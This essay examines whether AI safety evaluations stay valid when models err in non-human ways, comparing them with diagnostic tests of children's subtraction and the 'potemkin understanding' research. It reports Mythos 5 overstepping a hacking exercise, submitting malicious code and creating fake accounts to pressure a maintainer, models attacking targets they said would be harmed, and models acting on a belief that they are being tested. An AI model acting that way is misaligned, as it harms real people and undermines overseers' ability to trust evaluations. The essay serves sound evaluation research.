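# Are AI safety evaluations valid if AI systems do not make human kinds of errors?

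## Tests, validity and AI safety evaluations

AI safety evaluations are tests that developers, governments and independent researchers run on AI systems to find out whether the systems behave acceptably and whether they could help someone do serious harm. The results inform decisions about whether to release, restrict or withhold a system. Each test covers a limited number of situations, but the people who rely on the results care about far more that nobody has tested. Examiners have the same problem when they test people, but a few well-chosen questions are often enough because people misunderstand things in a limited number of regular ways. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems make errors that are comparably regular, and the value of a short safety test depends partly on the answer.

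*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of whether a model would sabotage research. In the test scenarios, the model works as a research assistant inside a leading AI company, and some of its tasks are on AI safety. The researchers confirmed no instances of sabotage. They therefore had no examples for tuning the AI system that graded the transcripts, so they relied on reading transcripts themselves.

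At the least, this result shows that human readers found no sabotage in those transcripts. One could also claim that the model would behave well in further scenarios by the same authors, that it would behave well over months of work at a real company, or that it has no tendency to sabotage research. These broader claims need support from something besides the transcripts.

The systems under test are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to follow instructions, use software tools and carry out long tasks. An item is one question, task or scenario in a test. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) distinguish closed-ended items, where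 the model picks from given options, from open-ended items, where it produces something new. Most of the safety tests discussed here are open-ended, and such items usually need a human or AI judge.

### What a model tends to do and what it could do

An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives, cheats, refuses harmful requests or stays within its instructions. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by respecting the limits it is given. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something seriously harmful, or help someone else do it, regardless of how it usually behaves.

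Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document published with the model in September, contains both kinds. Its main alignment evaluation is an automated audit. An investigator model places Mythos 5.1 in simulated situations, playing the users and often the tools, and a judge model scores its conduct on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these sessions from roughly 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5, another recent Claude model, and better than its direct predecessor, Mythos 5. The audit is one input to Anthropic's overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, which has risen from "very low" to "low".

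Outside testing prompted that change. When Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour. In July AISI discovered that the same model had misbehaved during a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network while it had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, AISI reported, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm followed. AISI tested the model without the public version's cyber safeguards, so the runs do not show how it would have behaved for ordinary users.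 The June audit may still have been right about its own scenarios, but the runs are a strong reason not to treat its result as a measure of the model's conduct in general.

The dangerous-capability evaluations in the Mythos 5.1 card include tests on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is for a model that could replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Experts worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights that a world-leading expert could give. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic concluded from this and several other tests that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, and it released the general-access version with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

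### Validity belongs to the conclusion

The educational measurement theorist Michael Kane held that validity belongs to the interpretation or use of a test score, not to the test itself. A spelling test may give good grounds for a conclusion about spelling but poor grounds for one about intelligence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this argument-based account to machine learning. It writes the structure as M ∧ A → I: a measurement M, together with assumptions A, implies an intended inference I. Some theorists hold that validity is a property of the test, which is valid if, say, the trait it is meant to measure causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary, one about what validity is and the other about how to establish it.

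Establishing it takes four steps on their scheme. The researcher states the intended inference, lists the conditions under which it would hold, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence will bear. Larger inferences break down into smaller ones, and each adds conditions of its own. Applied to AISI's sabotage test, the steps most relevant to safety look like this:

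| Inference | What it would claim about the sabotage test | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would do equally well on other scenarios from the same source | The scenarios are independent of the model, are a random sample from the source, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do equally well on other sabotage tests | Results hold up across related tests and ways of scoring |
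| Conceptualisation | It does not sabotage research, in the full sense of the word | The scenarios capture what sabotage is and cover its main forms, and the scoring recognises it |
| Decision | A company should let it work on safety research | The rule for acting on the result reflects the real costs and benefits, is fair to those affected, and has no harmful wider effects |

A chain of this kind fails if any link fails, and it can support one conclusion but not a closely related one. Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that served for years as the standard test of image-recognition programs. When other researchers rebuilt the test from new photographs using the original procedure, the programs scored about 11 to 14 per cent worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores therefore supported conclusions about which program was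 better, but not about what share of such pictures a program would get right.

Anthropic restricts its audit in a similar way, noting that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. This is sensible, but deciding whether to release a model also requires knowing whether it is safe enough in absolute terms. Even an accurate score does not settle that decision without a rule fixed in advance. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, should not count as crossing the CB-2 threshold, but asks what higher number would have counted.

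### Having an ability and showing it

An ability is something a test-taker keeps between tests, while a performance is what it does on one occasion. A person's performance often does not match their ability. For example, a good pianist plays badly with cold hands, and a pupil who understands nothing may guess the right answer.

An AI system's test scores can differ from its abilities in unfamiliar ways. A model may be able to explain a dangerous procedure but score low because its developer trained it to refuse. For this reason, Anthropic took several of its biological test scores from a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, an earlier snapshot without the training to decline harmful requests.

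Alignment evaluations face the same problem, since a model can give the right answer about how to behave without behaving that way. AISI's researchers rebuilt the July hacking exercise as a simulation and also questioned Mythos 5 about the exercise's scope. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. On a test made up of direct questions, Mythos 5 would have received full marks in those situations. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

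A model may also act differently because it believes it is being tested. Anthropic looks for this with tools that read a model's internal states. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the tools linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The objection seems fair, because the audit would be too reassuring if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and too alarming if it behaves worse because it thinks nobody real is involved.

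A bad result on a safety test is therefore stronger evidence than a good one. Barring luck or a faulty grader, a model that completes a dangerous task is capable of it. A model that fails may still be capable of it, since it may have refused, received poor instructions or run out of time. Similarly, a single attack on a stranger's software shows that the model will attack under some conditions, but a run without an attack does not rule out attacks under other conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model reasoned that its targets were simulated.

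### Sampling and diagnosis

There are two quite different ways to get from a few observed performances to a claim about many unobserved ones.

A sampling inference uses a test-taker's results on items drawn at random from a defined source to estimate how it would do on the rest of that source. The mathematics is the same as for an opinion poll. If f(x) is the model's answer to item x, y is the correct answer, and ℓ is a rule that scores the error, then the average error on n sampled items, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), estimates the expected error over the whole source, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], and the estimate gets closer as n grows. Freiesleben and Zezulka list sufficient conditions for this inference: the items are independent of the model (for instance, it has not trained on them), they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them.

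A driving test could work the same way. Suppose an inspector picks 100 moments at random from a year of someone's trips around Leeds and finds that the driver handled 95 of them well. The driver's true rate for those trips then probably lies between about 89 and 98 per cent. The inspector needs no theory of why drivers make mistakes, so the method would work equally well on a driverless car. But the result covers only that year's trips in Leeds, and sampling more moments from them would not show how well the driver would handle snow on a mountain pass.

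Real driving examiners, by contrast, spend well under an hour watching a candidate perform a few chosen manoeuvres, perhaps a roundabout, a hill start and a turn across oncoming traffic. On that basis, the state licenses the candidate to drive on every road in the country, at night and in the rain. This is a diagnostic inference, which reaches a much broader conclusion from far fewer items. Knowledge of how learners go wrong justifies it. They misjudge gaps, forget to check the blind spot, or lose track of the car while attending to the road, and the examiner picks manoeuvres that would reveal those faults. No examiner checks whether the candidate can tell a white lorry from a bright sky, because no learner with normal eyesight has that problem. A driverless car might have it and still complete every manoeuvre perfectly, because the manoeuvres were chosen to reveal human faults.

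So strange errors do not undermine a sampling inference if the sample is random and large enough, but they do threaten diagnostic inferences, which safety evaluations rely on a good deal. Anthropic says the simulated scenarios in its audit are not drawn from the distribution of real deployments, which lets the company target the situations it thinks "most telling or dangerous". Choosing telling situations requires some knowledge of how models misbehave. Yet Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly on the basis of such work in its alignment assessment, that severe and pervasive misalignment of which the company is unaware is unlikely. The company also gives other arguments, including experience with earlier models, but the argument from the assessment still assumes that a badly misaligned model would have shown its misalignment in the scenarios tested.

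### Three ways for errors to be alien

Writers who call AI errors "alien" may mean any of three things. Each can occur without the others, and each would undermine a different part of the examiner's reasoning.

Non-human kinds of errors may mean that AI systems find different test items hard than people do. Examiners commonly let a difficult task stand in for easier ones. For example, a driving candidate who can reverse round a corner need not also prove that she can drive forwards. This works only if the test-taker finds the same tasks difficult as the people the test was designed for. Item response theory, the standard statistical treatment of test scores, likewise assigns each item a single difficulty for all test-takers. Expert testers found Mythos 5.1 very strong at literature reviews and high-level planning, but also caught it making scaling errors of an order of magnitude. Specialists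 make such errors too, but skill at reviews and planning would ordinarily be some evidence that a person is less likely to make them.

The claim that AI systems do not make human kinds of errors may instead mean that their wrong answers are of a different kind. A driverless car that mistakes a lorry for sky may fail no more often than a learner does, and on no harder roads, but the manoeuvres in a driving test were not chosen to expose that mistake. This would do the most harm to a keystone set, a minimal set of items that nobody who misunderstands a concept would answer entirely correctly, because its validity depends on how completely its designers have listed the possible misunderstandings.

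The remaining possibility is that AI errors are less consistent than human ones. A driving examiner watches one hill start because a learner who can do it today can generally do it tomorrow. If a test-taker succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails on the next, one success shows little, even when the task is well chosen and the mistake familiar. AI systems vary a great deal in how consistent they are. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude models a login screen but no password, every model tried to guess the credentials in every run, so a single run would have revealed this behavior. In AISI's hacking exercise, by contrast, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs, so an evaluator who checked one run at random would have had about a four in five chance of seeing nothing wrong.

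## Why a few questions can show what a person understands

A driving examiner can choose revealing manoeuvres because instructors have spent generations watching learners make mistakes. Teachers never write down most knowledge of this sort, but children's subtraction is an exception. In the late 1970s researchers, first at the Massachusetts company Bolt Beranek and Newman and later at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, described children's errors so precisely that a computer could reproduce them.

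### Bugs in children's arithmetic

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher had believed for much of the school year that he made arithmetic errors at random. When a word problem required him to add 2,975 and 1,828 miles, he answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. So 5 + 8 gave him 1, 7 + 2 gave 9, 9 + 8 gave 1, and 2 + 1 gave 3. He knew which numbers the word problem required him to add, but his teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

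John Seely Brown and Richard Burton borrowed the programming term "bug" for a fault like this. A bug is a small change to a correct procedure, such as a missing step, that produces wrong answers in a consistent pattern. Their program BUGGY broke addition and subtraction into small sub-procedures. It could replace any of these with a faulty version and then work problems as a pupil with that fault would. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), they used this system to diagnose 1,300 pupils from 20,000 test items.

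Collins (1978), a colleague at the same company, summarises the results for pupils in the fourth to sixth grades, roughly nine to twelve years old, in *Explicating the Tacit Knowledge in Teaching and Learning*. About 40 per cent used an essentially correct procedure, about 40 per cent made systematic errors, and 20 per cent made errors that the program classed as random. Around two thirds of the pupils who were not subtracting correctly therefore had bugs. The most common bug, which 107 pupils had, was to change a 0 to a 9 when borrowing from it but not go on to borrow from the next column, which gives 158 for 103 − 45 instead of 58. Another 54 pupils subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever was on top.

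Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, attribute a bug to a pupil only if it predicts, over a whole test, which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. A match that close is unlikely to be due to chance. By then the group had analysed several thousand tests and catalogued 89 bugs, and it was finding few new ones. This may be the most important result for diagnostic testing, because an examiner can choose items to expose every likely mistake only if the number of likely mistakes is limited. Counts vary. Orey (1987), in *Error Patterns*, gives 110 single bugs and 20 combinations, but even that is tiny compared with the number of conceivable ways to get a subtraction wrong.

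Brown and VanLehn propose that there are so few bugs because a pupil with an incomplete procedure gets stuck and then improvises in one of a few simple ways, such as skipping the step or doing it in a different column. They wanted a theory that would generate all the bugs that children have and no "star bugs", their term for procedures so absurd that expert diagnosticians agree no child will ever follow them. The theory generated only 22 of the 89 known bugs, and an extension that they admitted was ad hoc brought this to 43. So the evidence that the list of bugs is nearly complete comes mostly from observing a great many children, and much less from understanding why no other bugs could occur.

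The list also depends on how the children learned. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) discusses pupils who always borrow from the leftmost column, and so get 166 instead of 256 for 365 − 109. Their textbooks introduced borrowing only with two-column problems, where the next column to the left is also the leftmost. The examples therefore fit both the correct rule and the wrong one, and a pupil can pick the wrong one by chance. A different textbook might have prevented this bug and caused others.

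### Choosing the questions

With a catalogue like this, an examiner can work out in advance what each question will reveal. Take 52 − 27, where the correct answer is 25. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one will answer 35, and so will a pupil who borrows correctly for the units but forgets to reduce the tens. The examiner can tell that both pupils have made a mistake, but not which mistake each has made. For 61 − 38, where the correct answer is 23, the first pupil will answer 37 and the second 33, so the examiner can tell them apart.

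The problem 52 − 27 fails to separate the two bugs because both give the same units digit. When the bottom digit b is larger than the top digit t, the pupil who ignores the order writes b − t, and the pupil who borrows writes 10 + t − b. These are equal only when b − t = 5, as with 7 and 2. An examiner who knew about both bugs would avoid such pairs and could have separated the bugs with 61 − 38 alone.

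However, two-digit questions cannot expose every bug in the catalogue:

| What the pupil does | 52 − 27 | 61 − 38 | 403 − 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts correctly | 25 | 23 | 258 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 35 | 37 | 342 |
| Borrows without reducing the next column | 35 | 33 | 368 |
| Always borrows from the leftmost column | 25 | 23 | 168 |
| Changes a 0 to a 9 but borrows no further | 25 | 23 | 358 |

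The pupils in the last two rows get full marks on the two-digit questions, so an examiner who asked only those would conclude that they could subtract. But the answer to 403 − 145 is different in every row, so that one question is enough to diagnose any of the four faults. It would still miss some other faults, such as subtracting incorrectly only when both numbers are prime.

The table also shows why a total score can mislead. Four pupils have exactly one bug each, but two of them score zero and the other two score two out of three. Collins notes that on real tests, too, one bug in a basic step can produce many more wrong answers than several bugs in the more advanced steps.

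### Concept inventories and tables of skills

Concept inventories apply this approach to multiple-choice questions. The best known is the Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992 to test whether physics students understand Newton's mechanics. One question describes a large truck colliding head-on with a small car and asks how the forces compare. By Newton's third law they are equal, but many students answer that the truck exerts the greater force, presumably because the car is damaged more. The designers based the wrong options on mistakes students had made when explaining motion in their own words. A wrong answer therefore indicates which misconception a student has, as 37 or 33 does for subtraction. But a student whose misconception is not among the options still has to choose one, and the examiner will misread the choice or take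 it for a guess.

Diagnostic classification models use a table of the skills each item needs to estimate, from a pupil's right and wrong answers, which skills the pupil has. They don't need a catalogue of wrong ideas. They are useful because pupils with the same total score can have very different gaps. Gierl and Leighton (2025), in a teaching module on a related method, quote the psychologists Snow and Lohman, who say a score reflects a mixture of skills, strategies and knowledge. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses as its human benchmark a fraction-subtraction test taken by 536 pupils. The test has 15 items and covers five skills, such as simplifying a fraction or borrowing from a whole number. Each pupil has or lacks each skill, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns.

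In the simplest models of this kind, every item has two error rates. The slip rate s is the probability that somebody who has all the necessary skills gets the item wrong, and the guess rate g is the probability that somebody who lacks at least one of them gets it right. Suppose s is 10 per cent, g is 20 per cent, and half of the class has the skill being tested. After one correct answer, the probability that a pupil has the skill is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. After two it is 95 per cent, and after three it is 99 per cent.

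This arithmetic, which makes short tests look very good, assumes that slips and guesses on different items are independent and that the pupil's skills do not change during the test. If a pupil has learned a trick that happens to work on all three items, the second and third correct answers add almost no evidence of understanding.

### Where the inference fails for people

VanLehn reports that pupils' bugs can appear and disappear over short periods without any teaching, sometimes in the middle of a test. Brown and VanLehn had assumed that a child's bug would be as stable as a bug in a program, and they describe their first reaction to the contrary data as "shock and disbelief".

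One pupil's test paper, which VanLehn reproduces, shows how badly this can mislead an examiner. The pupil did not know which column to borrow from in longer problems. On some questions she skipped the reduction, on others she borrowed from the correct column, and later in the test she borrowed from the leftmost one. An examiner who looked at a single question could have reached any of three diagnoses, one of which was that she understood borrowing. It took a whole page of subtractions to show that all three methods were ways of getting past the same gap in her knowledge. Brown and VanLehn's theory had predicted that pupils would switch between bugs related in this way.

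It is hard to say how common such switching is. Orey cites a study by Richard Young and Tim O'Shea in which only 2 of 51 test papers showed a change of procedure. That is reassuring, but the sample is small, and the answers of a child who changes method often may look random. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, estimate that subtraction-diagnosis programs failed to diagnose about half of the children. This is worse than Collins's figures suggest, although the programs and the groups of children differed. Even in primary-school subtraction, perhaps the most closely studied skill, a large minority of the pupils who make mistakes do not fit any entry in the catalogue.

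A correct diagnosis of a procedure may also reveal little about understanding. Orey gave five eight-year-olds a written subtraction test, then interviewed them while they worked on more tasks. He found no clear connection between the diagnoses from the test and those from the interviews. Five children are too few to settle the matter, but the difference between written work and understanding appears elsewhere too. Orey retells the story of a pupil who was paid to keep score at a bowling alley, which takes fairly complex mental arithmetic, but could not do the same calculations when his teacher set them as problems in class.

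Students can also answer correctly without understanding, by memorising. Someone who can recite that every action has an equal and opposite reaction may still think that the truck pushes harder than the car. This student would pass a test on the wording of the law, so concept inventories use questions about trucks and cars instead. This works only while the questions are unfamiliar, because students can memorise those answers too.

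Guessing is easier to deal with, because the examiner can ask more questions. A blind guess on a question with five options is right one time in five, but three blind guesses are all right only one time in 125. More questions help less with memorised answers, and they help with bug-switching only if the examiner looks at the pattern of answers instead of the total score.

A few good answers make it probable that a person understands something. How probable depends on the skill, the questions and what else the examiner knows. A teacher usually knows much more than the answers show, because she has watched the pupil for months and can ask a follow-up question when an answer looks odd.

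### How people generalise from one answer

Most people draw the same kind of conclusion all the time, without ever having seen a catalogue of bugs. Someone who hears a colleague explain a hard point of tax law will assume that she can fill in an ordinary tax return. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect*, studied what happens when people apply this habit to language models.

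In their online survey, respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from school chemistry and law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so in later rounds the researchers favoured pairs that seemed more likely to change it.

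People's revisions were fairly predictable. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a baseline that used only whether the tested model's answer was right. People revised their views more after wrong answers than after right ones, and failing an easy question counted heavily against a model. These revisions are reasonable if the test-taker is a person, since an adult who cannot name the colour of grass is unlikely to do well in chemistry.

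The language models often broke these expectations. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, worked out a quantity in an economics question but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of which footballer was playing in which position after several swaps, but failed on an almost identical puzzle. Vafa and colleagues point out that when models break expectations like this, a more capable model can be worse to rely on. For example, a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus can do more than a model limited to arithmetic. But people who see it do multivariable calculus will trust it with single-variable problems, which it gets wrong.

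Their evidence that this happens is weaker. They scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.569. When they weighted errors to suit a user who would rely on a model only if 99 per cent sure of it, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, but the best score was only 0.392. The comparison used 500 pairs of questions, and it used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. A gap that small is weak evidence that better models mislead people more.

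A small experiment in the paper's appendix tests more directly whether the habit works better for people than for machines. It used only high-school chemistry and simple logic questions, with human answers from 15 people. Respondents knew that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which. Their predictions were more accurate for the people, both when they expected a right answer and when they expected a wrong one. A difference in overall ability would not easily explain both results. Since respondents could not tell whom they were judging, it is more likely that the people's answers were coherent in a way that the models' answers were not.

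MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), a news article about the study, presents this as a general finding, but two kinds of question and 15 people are too few to support that. The models are also several generations old, and their particular mistakes are mostly of historical interest. The article suggests that people may generalise badly about language models because they have had so little practice with them, and that people may improve. They could improve only if the models' errors followed patterns that a person could learn, as teachers learn to recognise the common subtraction bugs.

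## The argument that this inference fails for AI systems

A year after their survey of how people generalise, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan co-wrote *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025), which makes a broader argument about tests. Developers judge language models by school and university exams, such as the Advanced Placement exams that many American pupils take. A pupil cannot do well on a good game theory exam without understanding game theory. The paper argues that a model could, if it misunderstands the subject in ways that people do not.

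The argument depends on the assumption that a few well-chosen questions can rule out every misunderstanding a person might have. Research on subtraction bugs makes this assumption plausible, though with more exceptions than Mancoridis and colleagues allow for. For the same questions to show that a model understands, they must also rule out every misunderstanding the model might have. Most of the evidence that they often fail to do so comes from the researchers' own experiments.

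### Interpretations and keystone sets

Mancoridis and colleagues treat understanding as a way of sorting examples. Let X be the set of all text strings relevant to a concept, such as all the poems that might be haiku. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1}, which gives 1 to the strings its holder considers valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f∗, is correct. The set Fₕ contains every interpretation a person might have, and Fₗ contains every interpretation a language model might have.

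A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f∗(x) for every x in S, then f = f∗. So a person who sorts the strings in S correctly will sort every other string correctly too. A model has potemkin understanding if it sorts everything in S correctly but its interpretation is not f∗. Each string it gets wrong is called a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, the sham settlements of Russian legend.

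Suppose that X contains just ten poems, that a haiku is any poem with three lines of five, seven and five syllables, and that people have only six wrong ideas about haiku. Two of the poems might be enough to expose all six. One is not a haiku, because its lines have six, six and five syllables. The other is a haiku because its lines have five, seven and five syllables, even though it doesn't rhyme, is about a parking fine and mentions no season.

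| What the person thinks a haiku is | Is the 6-6-5 poem a haiku? | Is the parking-fine poem a haiku? |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | No | Yes |
| Any poem with three lines | Yes | Yes |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables in total | Yes | Yes |
| Three lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | No | No |
| A 5-7-5 poem about nature | No | No |
| A 5-7-5 poem that rhymes | No | No |
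| A 5-7-5 poem that mentions a season | No | No |

Only a person with the correct idea answers no to the 6-6-5 poem and yes to the parking-fine poem. If only one of the poems were used, someone with a wrong idea could still answer correctly, so the pair is a keystone set.

Now suppose that a model could have any possible interpretation of the ten poems. Each poem either counts as a haiku or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 interpretations. Correct answers about two poems leave the other eight open, so 2⁸ = 256 interpretations remain, and 255 of them are wrong. A third correct answer would leave 127 wrong ones, and a fourth would leave 63. The examiner would have to ask about all ten poems to rule out every wrong interpretation.

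Real models are surely less erratic than this, since they learn from human writing, including a great deal about haiku. But nobody has a list of a model's possible misunderstandings like the catalogue of subtraction bugs, so an examiner cannot check whether two questions, or even twenty, rule them all out.

Mancoridis and colleagues accept that sampling inferences still work for further questions from the same exam. They object to drawing conclusions about other uses of the concept, which are usually what people care about outside exams.

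### Strange misunderstandings that a test would still catch

The paper's formal result, that keystone sets are a valid test for models if Fₗ = Fₕ, is correct. But the abstract says that exams are valid *only* if models misunderstand concepts in ways that mirror human misunderstandings. This does not follow, because the test works as long as no wrong interpretation in Fₗ agrees with f∗ on every string in S.

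For example, a model might believe that a poem containing the word "fine" is never a haiku, which presumably no person has ever believed. This model would reject the parking-fine poem and fail the test. Another model might have the same belief about the word "otter". No human makes that mistake either, but the model would pass if neither poem mentions otters.

A potemkin therefore proves that one keystone set is inadequate for one model, but a different set might be adequate. If researchers learned which mistakes models tend to make, they could write questions to expose them, as teachers can for subtraction using Brown and Burton's catalogue.

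The framework also assumes that each test-taker has one fixed interpretation. Some pupils in the subtraction studies changed methods halfway through a test, and a language model may answer the same question differently on different attempts. The argument is more realistic when stated in terms of probabilities. Suppose that half the people and half the models tested understand a concept, and that all of those who understand it pass the test. If 1 per cent of the people who misunderstand it also pass, then a person who passes has a 99 per cent chance of understanding it. If 30 per cent of the models that misunderstand it pass, then a model that passes has only a 77 per cent chance. These figures are invented, but they show that an experiment would have to measure how often test-takers who misunderstand a concept pass anyway, both among models and among people.

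Mancoridis and colleagues' definitions also apply to safety tests, although their paper does not discuss them. Each x is a situation, and f(x) is 1 if the model behaves acceptably in it. As with haiku, the test would still be valid even if the misbehaviour were entirely unlike a person's, as long as at least one of the tested situations brought it out.

### Defining a concept and using it

For their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystone questions. They reason that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what a haiku is. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The researchers graded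 the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2 per cent of them correct.

They then gave each model tasks on the concepts it had defined correctly. In classification tasks, the model had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation tasks, it had to produce an instance that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In editing tasks, it had to change an example into an instance of the concept, or into something that was not one. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks the model got wrong.

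In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete a third line to rhyme with "out", and it chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they do not.

The overall potemkin rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The final published version gives 0.44 for classification in its main results but 0.55 in its appendix. The classification rates for the seven models average 0.55, so 0.44 looks like a misprint.

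These three numbers are not on the same scale. Someone who classified examples by tossing a coin would get half of them wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make 1 mean no better than chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that models misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples. The figures for generation must be plain failure rates, because Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL both have a rate of 1.00, with a standard error of zero, for generating game theory examples, which is possible only if every one of their answers was wrong. The standard errors for editing also fit undoubled figures. Halving the generation and editing rates would therefore wrongly suggest that models failed only a fifth of those tasks.

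With the doubling removed, the averages over the seven models are as follows:

| Share of tasks failed after a correct definition | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

If these rates measured how well models understand the concepts, roughly the same subjects should be hardest in all three tasks. But game theory was the subject where models did best at classifying examples and by far the worst at generating them.

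The extra conditions are a likely reason. For Pareto optimality, a model had to fill a three-by-three table with payoffs for two players so that it had exactly the requested number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any number. A student who understood the concept perfectly could still make a mistake on this task. One of the listed conditions seems impossible to meet. It requires that no number appear twice among both players' payoffs in a symmetric game, but in such a game every payoff available to one player is also available to the other. That condition affects only one concept in nine, but it suggests that some failures are not misunderstandings.

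The overall editing rate also largely reflects the models' performance in game theory, which accounted for 630 of the 791 edited examples. The models did rather better in the other two subjects.

The classification results for psychological biases are hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that the labels are open to dispute. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired psychologists through the freelancing site Upwork to say whether each post showed particular biases. Three psychologists judged each case and the majority decided the label. In one post, a 19-year-old man worries because his girlfriend is private and keeps her phone away from him. Competent judges could easily disagree about whether he shows "naive cynicism", the tendency to assume that other people have selfish motives. Yet a two-to-one vote counts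 as much as a unanimous one, and a model that agrees with the outvoted psychologist is marked as misunderstanding the concept. Models had more trouble with classification in this subject than in any other, but it is hard to tell how much of that trouble came from misunderstanding the concepts and how much from disputable labels.

None of this explains the whole effect. The rhyme example is a plain mistake. The literary and game theory classification tasks had balanced sets of true and false examples, and most of their labels are easier to defend. Models that could define the concepts in these tasks still misclassified about a quarter of the examples.

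### Whether a definition is a good keystone

Definitions make poor keystone questions because people can memorise them, as some physics students do with Newton's third law. University mathematics students who have learned a formal definition often still sort examples by their resemblance to familiar cases, and sometimes contradict themselves.

A definition is probably an even worse test of understanding for a language model. Definitions of well-known concepts appear many times in its training text, so it may be able to produce one regardless of what else it can do. When 94 per cent of answers to a question are correct, the question can do little to distinguish models that understand from those that do not.

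Models can also be poor judges of definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would accept definitions of technical terms that researchers had altered to make them false. In 69 cases, every model accepted the false definition. In another 78, both of the models that reason before answering accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. For example, a false definition of "standby redundancy" said that a backup takes over when a failure occurs, without specifying that the failure must be in the main component. The reasoning model supplied the missing words itself and approved the definition. The researchers deliberately searched for such cases, so the counts are weak evidence of how often models make this mistake. But a model that reads a definition this charitably has given little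 evidence that it knows what the definition rules out.

Defenders of Mancoridis and colleagues could reply that this supports their conclusion, since it means that a test people rely on does not work for models. That seems right for definitions. But asking only for a definition is a bad test for people too. To show that *good* human tests fail for models, researchers would have to start with questions that people cannot pass by reciting a memorized answer.

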